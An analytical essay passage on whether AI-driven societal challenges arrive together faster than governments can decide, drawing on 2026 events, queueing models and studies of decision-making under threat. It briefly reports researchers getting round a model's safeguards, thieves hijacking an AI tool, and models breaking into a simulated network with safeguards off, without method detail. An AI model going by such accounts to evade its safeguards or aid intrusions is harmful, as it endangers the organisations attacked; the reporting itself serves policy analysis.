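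Other challenges need far more than a laboratory. A stock of lethal drones requires factories, and asteroid mining requires many rocket launches. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by its researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions about nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft often rest only on AI getting better, with little analysis of how hard these technologies are to build. Some of the grand challenges on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list would even arrive in two parts. A ruler could use AI to watch citizens as soon as the models were good enough, but replacing soldiers with machines would have to wait for robots.

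MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect faster research to lead to explosive industrial growth. If it did, factories would go up much faster than they do now, and the later challenges would arrive sooner after the earlier ones. There would still be a gap, since the research has to come first. The most likely pattern is a tight group of challenges that need only computers, followed by looser groups of challenges that need laboratories, then factories, then rockets.

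### The autumn of 2026

Several events between October and early December 2026 are relevant to the argument. The question for each is whether it would have happened then if AI had not become more capable.

| Event | Date | Did a capability gain cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| MI5's warning about biological weapons | 13 October | Not its timing: the speech is annual |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Yes |
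| Theft from the exchange Binance | Late October | Doubtful |
| New results on lattice cryptography | 30 November | Yes |
| Alarm over other, unpublished discoveries about encryption | Same week | Unknown |
| AI solves Britain's hardest hacking test | 1 December | Yes |
| UN working group on the Biological Weapons Convention | Due 7–11 December | No, long scheduled |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October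 with no human input. Two rival companies published the same result in one month, which looks much more like a shared rise in capability than luck. It is less clear whether the refutation was also a challenge. Theorists had to recheck a lot of work, but no government had an obvious decision to make.

The lattice results did force a decision. Governments are in the middle of switching to lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, found by an internal Claude model. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded almost at once that the attack does not break the main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue the switch. The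 US standards agency declared its continued confidence on 3 December, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) covers a separate alarm that week, over unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. Because the discoveries are secret, outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed to them.

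The hacking result came the day after Anthropic's papers. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off during the tests. The newer model had 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience now.

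The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance should not count as evidence for the threshold argument. The FBI blames North Korea's TraderTraitor (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, 2026). According to a Futurism report on Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal disputes accounts that emphasize AI. He argues that the tool belonged to Binance, that it was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. Thieves this patient might well have got in by deceiving an employee instead. Even if they could not have, they succeeded because Binance had trusted an AI tool with access, which is a matter of adoption more than of how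 capable the best models had become.

That leaves three events that a capability gain clearly caused. Two of them are dated within two days of each other, but this means little because the dates are publication dates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, had already reported early evidence that Astra might be Critical, so the ability to solve Zero Energy had probably existed for some months before AISI published. OpenAI's post also mentions a separate security incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, within the previous several weeks.

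The three events also all involve mathematics or computers, and two concern computer security, so they are poor evidence about biology, robots or jobs. The result is more modest for a list chosen in advance, such as the three areas that OpenAI tracks. The company's September announcement put one of them, cyberattacks, at the highest level. The events of autumn 2026 support the view that challenges which need only computers arrive close together, but they don't yet support the claim that all the others arrive with them.

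### Compared with industrialisation and with bad luck

In Britain a new challenge became acute about every nine years. The gaps appear much shorter among AI-driven challenges that need only computers. The digital fields that METR compared were within about two years of one another, open models follow the best ones within eight months, and expert-level results in biology and hacking came between early 2024 and 2025. As a rough guess, one to three years would separate the earliest and latest of these challenges. This guess is more about test results than about harm, and trends on tests can break down in ordinary use.

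Many of the challenges will probably arrive close together at first, as people who say "everything at once" expect, but those that depend on factories and rockets could easily take another decade or more. Over the whole list, then, AI might resemble a faster industrialisation.

The arrival of one challenge is a warning about the rest when they share a driver, but not when they coincide by chance. The pandemic gave nobody a reason to expect the war in Ukraine. If AI breaks into a well-defended network, however, officials have good reason to ask how soon it could pose a similar threat in biology.

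The shared driver, AI capability, has also not declined so far, so each challenge that becomes live stays live while the next ones arrive, and they pile up as Britain's did. In the earlier example of eight challenges, a society could recover in the quiet years between surges.

The best way to test the argument is to see whether the gap between hacking and biology is closing. Researchers could do this by repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with the models of late 2026. If novices with AI finished the work several times as often as novices without it, biology would be only a year or two behind hacking, and the case for correlated arrival would extend beyond computers for the first time. If they still did no better, laboratory skill would look like a barrier that faster models don't remove.

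## Would they come faster than institutions can decide?

Whether institutions keep up depends on how fast hard questions arise and how fast people can answer them. A government that settled each question in a few months could cope with several AI-driven challenges in three years. Industrial Britain had about nine years between new problems and still fell behind, because it took around forty years to settle each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect asymmetric acceleration, in which the speed at which hard questions arise increases much more than the speed at which people can answer them.

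### The last century at ten times the speed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timeline, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and nuclear close calls come more than once a year. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine, the captain wrongly believes that war has begun, and an officer, Vasily Arkhipov, has less than an hour to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

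President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on the morning of 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on the evening of the 22nd. In between, most of his advisers moved away from their first preference, an air strike. His brother Robert, the attorney general, took part in the deliberations and later wrote that if they had had to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". That is one participant's judgement, but the advisers' change of mind is on record. At ten times the speed, the six and a half days between the president's learning of the missiles and his announcement would shrink to less than 16 hours.

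If everything had sped up tenfold, including thought, speech, sleep and ships, the advisers would have held the same meetings and reached the same decision, and the 31 hours would have felt to them like 13 days. The danger comes from processes that stay slow while technology speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century lasts a hundred years and brings the same inventions, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, so officials have a tenth of the time to think about the atomic bomb.

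The first version combines two effects that can occur separately, more crises per year and less time in each. Faster research would plausibly cause more crises, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten them. The length of the Cuban missile crisis depended on how quickly Soviet crews could finish the launch sites and how quickly ships could cross the Atlantic, not on the pace of research. AI would shorten a crisis mainly when AI itself determines the pace of events, as when a model breaks into a company's network within hours.

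The second version underestimates how fast people would act, since institutions can hurry. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which gave ministers sweeping emergency powers, less than a week after the government introduced it. To move that fast, Parliament gave up most of the usual scrutiny and set other business aside, which is hard to do for ten emergencies at once.

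### A queue of decisions

In a simple model from queueing theory, one office settles decisions one at a time, in the order they arrive. Decisions arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, and the office can settle *c* per year when it is busy. As long as *c* is larger than *a*, the average time between a decision's arrival and its settlement is 1/(*c* − *a*) years.

| Arrivals a year (*a*) | Capacity a year (*c*) | Average time to settle a decision | Average number unsettled |
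|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 year | 2 |
| 20 | 30 | About 5 weeks | 2 |
| 20 | 24 | 3 months | 5 |
| 20 | 18 | No limit | Grows by 2 a year |

Multiplying the arrival rate by the average time gives the last column.

The second row shows uniform acceleration from the first. Arrivals and capacity both rise tenfold. The office still has two decisions pending on average, but it settles each in a tenth of the time. In the third row, the office works eight times as fast as in the first, yet more than twice as many decisions are pending. In the fourth, it works six times as fast and never catches up. Whether a backlog builds therefore depends on the ratio of arrivals to capacity. If arrivals rose to 20 a year and capacity stayed at 3, the backlog would reach about 170 after ten years.

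The ratio also matters more as the office nears capacity. If an office can make 24 decisions a year, a 15% rise in arrivals, from 20 a year to 23, lengthens the average time to a decision from three months to a year. An office that seems to be coping could therefore develop long delays after a modest increase in work.

Speed still matters when something outside the office sets the deadline. In this model, the share of decisions that take longer than *t* years is e to the power −(*c* − *a*)*t*. If every decision were due within six months, the office in the second row would miss the deadline less than 1% of the time, the one in the third row about 14%, and the slow office in the first row about 61%, even though it keeps up over the long run. That might be tolerable for pension reform, but an epidemic keeps spreading while a ministry works through its backlog.

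The model leaves out that governments have many offices working at once and handle urgent matters first. Governments can also rush a decision instead of letting it wait, so overload may lead to worse decisions rather than delays. Real decisions vary in difficulty more than those in the model, which lengthens the average wait, and a late decision can make further decisions necessary, which raises *a*. Nobody has measured *a* or *c* for a real government, so the numbers above illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

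The most important simplification for challenges with a common driver is the assumption that decisions arrive independently. Suppose the same twenty decisions a year come in five clumps of four. If the office can settle 24 a year, the average time to settle one rises from three months to seven and a half. For clumps of *k* decisions, the average time is (*k* + 1)/2 times as long. Correlated arrival therefore makes decisions take longer even when institutions have enough capacity for the yearly total.

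### How fast is AI progress now?

The most dramatic evidence that hard questions could come faster is from mathematics. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the annual rate is about sixteen times the old record. That pace cannot last long on this list, because the other 68 problems would run out in little more than a year.

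Each result that OpenAI released in October also cost little. Leech and colleagues put the figure very roughly at between $100 and $1,000, for about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The 372 results came from some 4,000 problems that the company gave its model. At those prices, the number of results depends heavily on how many problems a company chooses to try. A group that calls itself the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson reports that people on social media widely mocked the complaint, but the mathematicians who have to absorb the results do not control how fast they arrive.

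Mathematics is a single field that suits AI unusually well. Pretraining loss is a broader measure of progress. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that they are key to understanding how AI advances. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and measure loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would have suggested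 a slowdown.

One ordinary explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for the previous two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that ended this gap, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break. If this explanation is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power. gw does not claim to have proved it, but thinks that any more exciting explanation has to account for the break better. That seems right, particularly since the steep stretch covers less than a year.

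Loss is also an imperfect guide to what models can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Capability can therefore rise sharply with little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026 the reverse seems to have happened, when loss broke from its trend but the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use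 additional output, such as longer reasoning.

There is better evidence for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason at length before answering. A single new method can speed up progress without starting the self-sustaining loop of an intelligence explosion.

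Google looked for that loop in its own work and concluded, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both statements can be true, because if each advance takes more effort than the last, a good deal of AI help may be necessary just to keep progress on its previous trend.

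The mathematical results are also compatible with steady progress. Models solve few famous problems until they are good enough, and then solve many within months, so a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden burst of results. Decisions would join the queue in the same way if challenges arise when AI reaches particular levels of capability. The evidence from 2026 supports sudden bursts in particular fields better than it supports a general speed-up in AI research, a claim that rests mainly on one company's loss figures.

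### Invention and adoption

None of these measures counts decisions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the pace of invention is a poor guide to the pace of social change. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as language models, from companies building products with them, individuals adopting those products, and the slower diffusion in which organisations, habits and laws change to make good use of them. Diffusion goes only as fast as people and institutions change, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve very quickly.

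Their main precedent is electricity. At first, factory owners replaced their central steam engines with large electric motors and gained little. The big gains came nearly forty years after the first central power station opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work and trained their staff to work differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. An American company's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed to work well until outside researchers tested it in a hospital and found it missed two-thirds of cases. They also cite survey evidence that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

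The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays more systematically in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delays varied a great deal and were shorter for newer technologies. A 45-year lag would give governments far longer to prepare than an intelligence explosion would.

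AI faces few of these delays in first reaching a country, which is what Comin and Hobijn's lags describe, because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. But Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that while the lag between rich and poor countries had narrowed, the gap in how intensively they use new technologies had widened. AI could reach nearly every country on the day of its release and still take many years to change how a hospital or a tax office works.

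A better reply is that AI can do some of the adapting itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but a capable AI system might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff or take over the job. This can happen quickly, as the companies that build AI show. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Discussing that report in METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done.

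Adoption should be easiest at these firms, though, and software is the work AI does best. Even there, more output does not always mean more usable work. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard automated test. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most of the economy will adapt much more slowly than the AI companies have, although their evidence on working hours is two years old and the systems have improved a lot since.

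### Challenges that need no wide adoption

Only some of the challenges, such as job losses and disputes over the moral status of AI systems, arrive as fast as AI is adopted. If adoption is slow, governments have time to watch these challenges develop and correct their own mistakes.

Some AI-driven challenges can arrive before AI is widely adopted. A criminal group with a capable model can attack a hospital that has never used AI. One laboratory is enough to engineer a virus. Governments had to respond to the new attack on lattice cryptography as soon as Anthropic published it, before anyone had used it. A ruler who wants to replace soldiers with machines needs only one army to adopt them. The only adoption an intelligence explosion requires is an AI company automating its own research.

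Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the models, in measures such as email filters and better-protected software, and that defenders can use AI too. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. But thousands of hospitals, banks and town halls then have to install the repairs, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that such organisations change slowly. The same lag that gives governments years to think about jobs therefore leaves them exposed to hackers for longer. It would also delay any help officials got from AI in making decisions.

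Slow adoption can still let institutions keep up when they would otherwise fall behind. An office that can settle 18 decisions a year never catches up if 20 arrive each year. If six of the twenty depended on wide adoption and came a decade later, the other fourteen would take three months each on average, including the wait. But the six would mostly be decisions that can wait, about work and public trust, while the fourteen would include decisions about hacking and engineered viruses, for which a month can be too long. By the same formula, about 72% of the fourteen would take more than a month.

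## Can the challenges be spread out over time?

An office takes longer to settle the same twenty decisions when they arrive in clumps than when they arrive separately, so governments and AI companies have a reason to spread out AI-driven challenges. They can delay a challenge, settle it before it arrives, or change which AI capability comes first.

### Delaying, settling early and reordering

Delay works best when little is lost by waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a delay of this kind, an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy within reach, to 99% of the speed of light would use less than a minute of the Sun's output. Whoever settled a star system first could probably hold it against latecomers, so one early launch might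 permanently decide who controls other star systems. But the probes would need around a decade to reach the ten nearest star systems and up to 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies, so waiting another twenty years would make almost no difference. No country can launch such a probe today, so none would give up much by signing. Enforcement is the weak point, because a single violation could defeat the agreement's purpose.

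Other challenges are easier to settle early, while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal in which the United States and China each promise that, if they win the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. They think both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

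The range of possible deals shrinks as one country becomes more likely to win. Suppose each country values a share of the future by its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A country with probability *p* of winning would then accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If each has a 50% chance, each would settle for 25%, which leaves half of the total to bargain over. If one has a 90% chance, it wants at least 81% and its rival at least 1%, so only 18% is left. Once the winner is certain, nothing is left. Overconfidence can also rule out a deal, because if both countries put their own chances at 80%, each demands at least 64% and no division satisfies both. Even if the countries sign a deal, it has to bind the eventual winner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard to arrange.

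Reordering leaves the challenge in place but ensures that the remedy is ready, or has reached the people who need it, before the challenge arrives. Anthropic tried this against hacking in April 2026, when it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

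According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first month, but fixing them was much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Part of the gap was because maintainers usually have 90 days to make a repair. But some also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

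About three months later, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity found that only 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings had reached the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 as fixed. Even at that rate, clearing the list would take about 25 years, though many of the findings are minor and some will prove to be mistakes. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

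The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also doubts that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI measured a jump in hacking ability in Mythos Preview, which is evidence against the stronger form of that doubt, but the complaint about repairs is harder to answer.

Organisations that own their code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic's business customers used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. A head start therefore helps most when defenders have the staff and authority to use it. It left the volunteers with a long queue of problems to deal with straight away.

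### When can a challenge wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could leave some problems to later AI systems, if those systems are trustworthy and far more capable. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster. But they think leaving a problem to later AI fails when the problem arises before AI can manage it, when the chance to deal with it passes early, or when the remedy takes years to put in place.

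These conditions can be written as a comparison of dates. Suppose AI good enough to solve a problem arrives in *H* years, the remedy then takes *R* years even with the AI's help, and the challenge arrives in *T* years. Waiting is safe only if *H* + *R* is no greater than *T* and no important opportunity closes before *H*. As an invented example, if the AI arrives in four years and the challenge in six, a remedy that takes eighteen months is ready in time. If progress is twice as fast, the AI arrives in two years and the challenge in three, so the same remedy is six months late. Faster progress therefore makes it harder to leave problems to later AI, unless it also shortens the remedy.

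The table applies the conditions to four of the grand challenges.

| Challenge | Does it arise before AI can manage it? | Does a chance to act close early? | Does the remedy take years? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses | Probably | Not clearly | Yes: protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, monitoring | No |
| A small group seizing power | Yes, with AI of only moderate ability | Yes: almost everyone opposes it now, while nobody knows who could do it | Partly: changing who holds office can take years | No |
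| Rights of AI systems | Unclear | Yes: early laws and product designs could set precedents | Yes: the research has hardly begun | Only in part |
| Nanotechnology | Probably not | None known | Unknown | Mostly |

The case against waiting is clearest for seizures of power. If a group used AI to take control of a country, a later and wiser AI system could hardly restore the balance, since the group would control that system too. For AI rights, it may be reasonable to leave the hardest questions about consciousness until better advice is available, but a law that treated AI systems purely as property would meanwhile give their owners an interest in keeping that law.

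International rules for the use of space can last for decades. The last major agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, and they expected new ones by around 2027. Negotiators who think of asteroid mining as a distant prospect could therefore set the rules for a period in which it becomes a large industry.

The judgement on nanotechnology rests on a guess that it will come late. MacAskill and Moorhouse still want a few people to study it now, because it could change how other challenges unfold. This is a sensible precaution, since anyone who puts off a problem may be wrong about the order in which technologies will arrive.

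### Software, chips or the whole industrial base

That order depends on what drives AI progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, improve chip technology, and help produce more chips, which eventually involves factories, power plants and robots. A software loop could run in existing data centres. The other two need new production lines or plants, so an explosion that depends on them would start more gradually, although it could still become very fast. Davidson and colleagues also think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, whereas one involving the whole industrial base would spread it over many.

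If software drives progress, very capable AI would exist before there are many robots to carry out its plans. Hacking, persuasion and the misuse of AI inside a leading company would come early, while drone armies and asteroid mining would come later. People could then leave some of the work on the later, physical challenges until AI can advise them. But whoever controls the software could gain a great advantage within months, before most governments had reacted.

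If progress depends on the whole industrial base, robots and factories multiply while AI is still improving. Lost manual jobs, automated armies and disputes over land and energy could then arrive before AI is good enough to help much with them. Governments would have warning, because factories can be counted from the air. More countries would have a say, but any agreement would also have to include more parties. Progress in chip technology is an intermediate case, and gives the few companies that make advanced chips an unusual amount of influence.

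The events of autumn 2026 do not show which of the three paths the world is on. Results in mathematics and computer security would come early on any of them, since they need no new factories.

### Staged releases in 2026

AI companies and the US government have tried several times to stagger access to hacking ability. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, passed requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of vetted defenders and infrastructure providers.

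Three days later the government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

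Anthropic reports that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested, including several already on sale, could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept a model from the public for 18 days over an ability the public already had. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports the objection that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage.

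Anthropic's new safeguard blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, because looking for flaws in software is part of writing it well.

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. Officials wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). OpenAI began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and planned a general release within weeks. It objected to making this "the long-term default", arguing that it would keep the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI blamed the restrictions on an in-between period in which the government had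 announced that it would evaluate new models but had not yet decided how.

The companies also disagree about how many defenders to trust with their models. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasts Anthropic's short list with OpenAI's programme for thousands of verified developers, although OpenAI reserved its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure. Giving more defenders access lets them repair more software, but it also gives thieves more accounts to steal.

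By November Anthropic had made its arrangement routine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for the other version. These measures did give some people an ability before others, usually by weeks or a few months. The number of attacks they prevented is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same year without them.

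### Rivals, open models and general ability

Competition limits how long one company can hold back a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models soon. A company that waits alone gives up customers and may delay the danger only until a rival's next release. Governments face the same problem, because an American order does not bind a Chinese developer.

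Open models set a firmer limit on how long the challenges can be delayed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, while the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Once a model is published, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Open models can also be cheap to run. An attempt at one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

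The gap need not keep shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer and slightly longer estimate for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, performed well below the newest closed models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

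Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models are already useful enough to attackers to make restrictions pointless. But if the hardest attacks still need a closed model, restrictions can buy a useful delay of a few months. The value of that delay depends on how fast defenders work. After almost five months, longer than AISI's lower estimate of the gap between open and closed models, Anthropic had reported about a tenth of its findings to the people who could fix them.

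In late October 2026, a wave of serious software flaws became public within days, and people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that emergency responders were strained but takes this as a sign that the system was working. This reading is plausible, because defenders with a head start should find and announce flaws. But the announcements came close together, and every organisation that used the affected software had to respond at once.

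A third difficulty is that one model has many abilities, so delaying a dangerous one can also delay useful ones. A government could once delay a bomb without delaying a vaccine, but a model that writes a hospital's software can also search that software for weaknesses. Safeguards for single domains partly solve this by letting a company sell a model's programming ability while withholding much of its hacking ability. They work only while the company controls the model, and they are imprecise where programming and hacking overlap.

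### Could earlier governments do better?

Governments have tried to spread challenges out over time before, with mixed results. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, mainly to protect its trade. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, memorized the designs, left in 1789 and was running a spinning mill in Rhode Island the next year. The ban could slow rivals but not stop them, because one person could carry the knowledge abroad in memory, and a published AI model is even easier to spread.

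Settling questions early has a better record. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned states from claiming the Moon, two years before anyone walked on it. Both still hold. Governments agreed partly because nobody had much to lose yet.

In 2020 many governments used lockdowns to spread out infections, so that fewer people needed a hospital bed at once and more infections happened after vaccines existed. Lockdowns saved lives, but they were expensive, and people lost patience. Neither lockdowns nor the treaties required a government to hold back a technology that its own companies were competing to sell.

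Nuclear weapons are the strongest example of holding back a technology. The United States had them alone for only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, but they then spread more slowly than expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1975, and today nine do. Treaties and alliances helped, and so did the need for enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can find. AI-driven challenges that need factories or rockets offer similar places to intervene, but they would probably arrive later anyway. The challenges most likely to arrive at the same time need only computers. Their nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which few companies can make. Controls on chips can delay the training of a new model, but they do much less to stop people from running one already published.

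## What does past evidence show about overloaded decision-makers?

Spreading challenges out is worthwhile only if people decide more slowly or less well when too much reaches them at once. Psychologists have studied this by frightening small teams in laboratories and by analysing what leaders said during international crises. Economists have studied what happens when the workloads of patent examiners and judges change suddenly. The economic studies provide much stronger evidence about cause and effect, but they cover routine decisions that officials make by the thousand.

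### Threat and rigidity

In 1981 the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that a serious threat makes people, groups and organisations rigid. Under threat, they pay attention to fewer sources of information, a few people at the top take control, and everyone falls back on familiar responses. During an ambush in Iraq, for example, a company's commanders assumed that the attack was small and interpreted conflicting reports to fit that view. They turned down help from their battalion and sent a rapid-reaction force into what proved to be a large ambush.

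*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) describes this case and an experiment that tested the theory on 26 three-person teams. Each team planned how to evacuate a group from hostile territory, and each member had information that the others lacked. Half the teams believed that the oxygen in the room might fall, which a physician had told them could make them vomit or faint. It never fell. These teams missed more of the relevant information, their leaders kept tighter control, and their plans contained far more errors. The gap in errors was about two standard deviations, so if errors followed a bell curve, the average threatened team did worse than about 98% of the unthreatened teams. With only 13 teams in each group, the true effect could be much smaller.

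Training removed some of the harm. In a second experiment, with 58 teams of Dutch officer cadets, Kamphuis taught some teams to recognise who knew what and to combine their knowledge. Threat damaged coordination only in the teams without this training. Kamphuis also concludes that threat does not impair tasks people perform by fixed rules.

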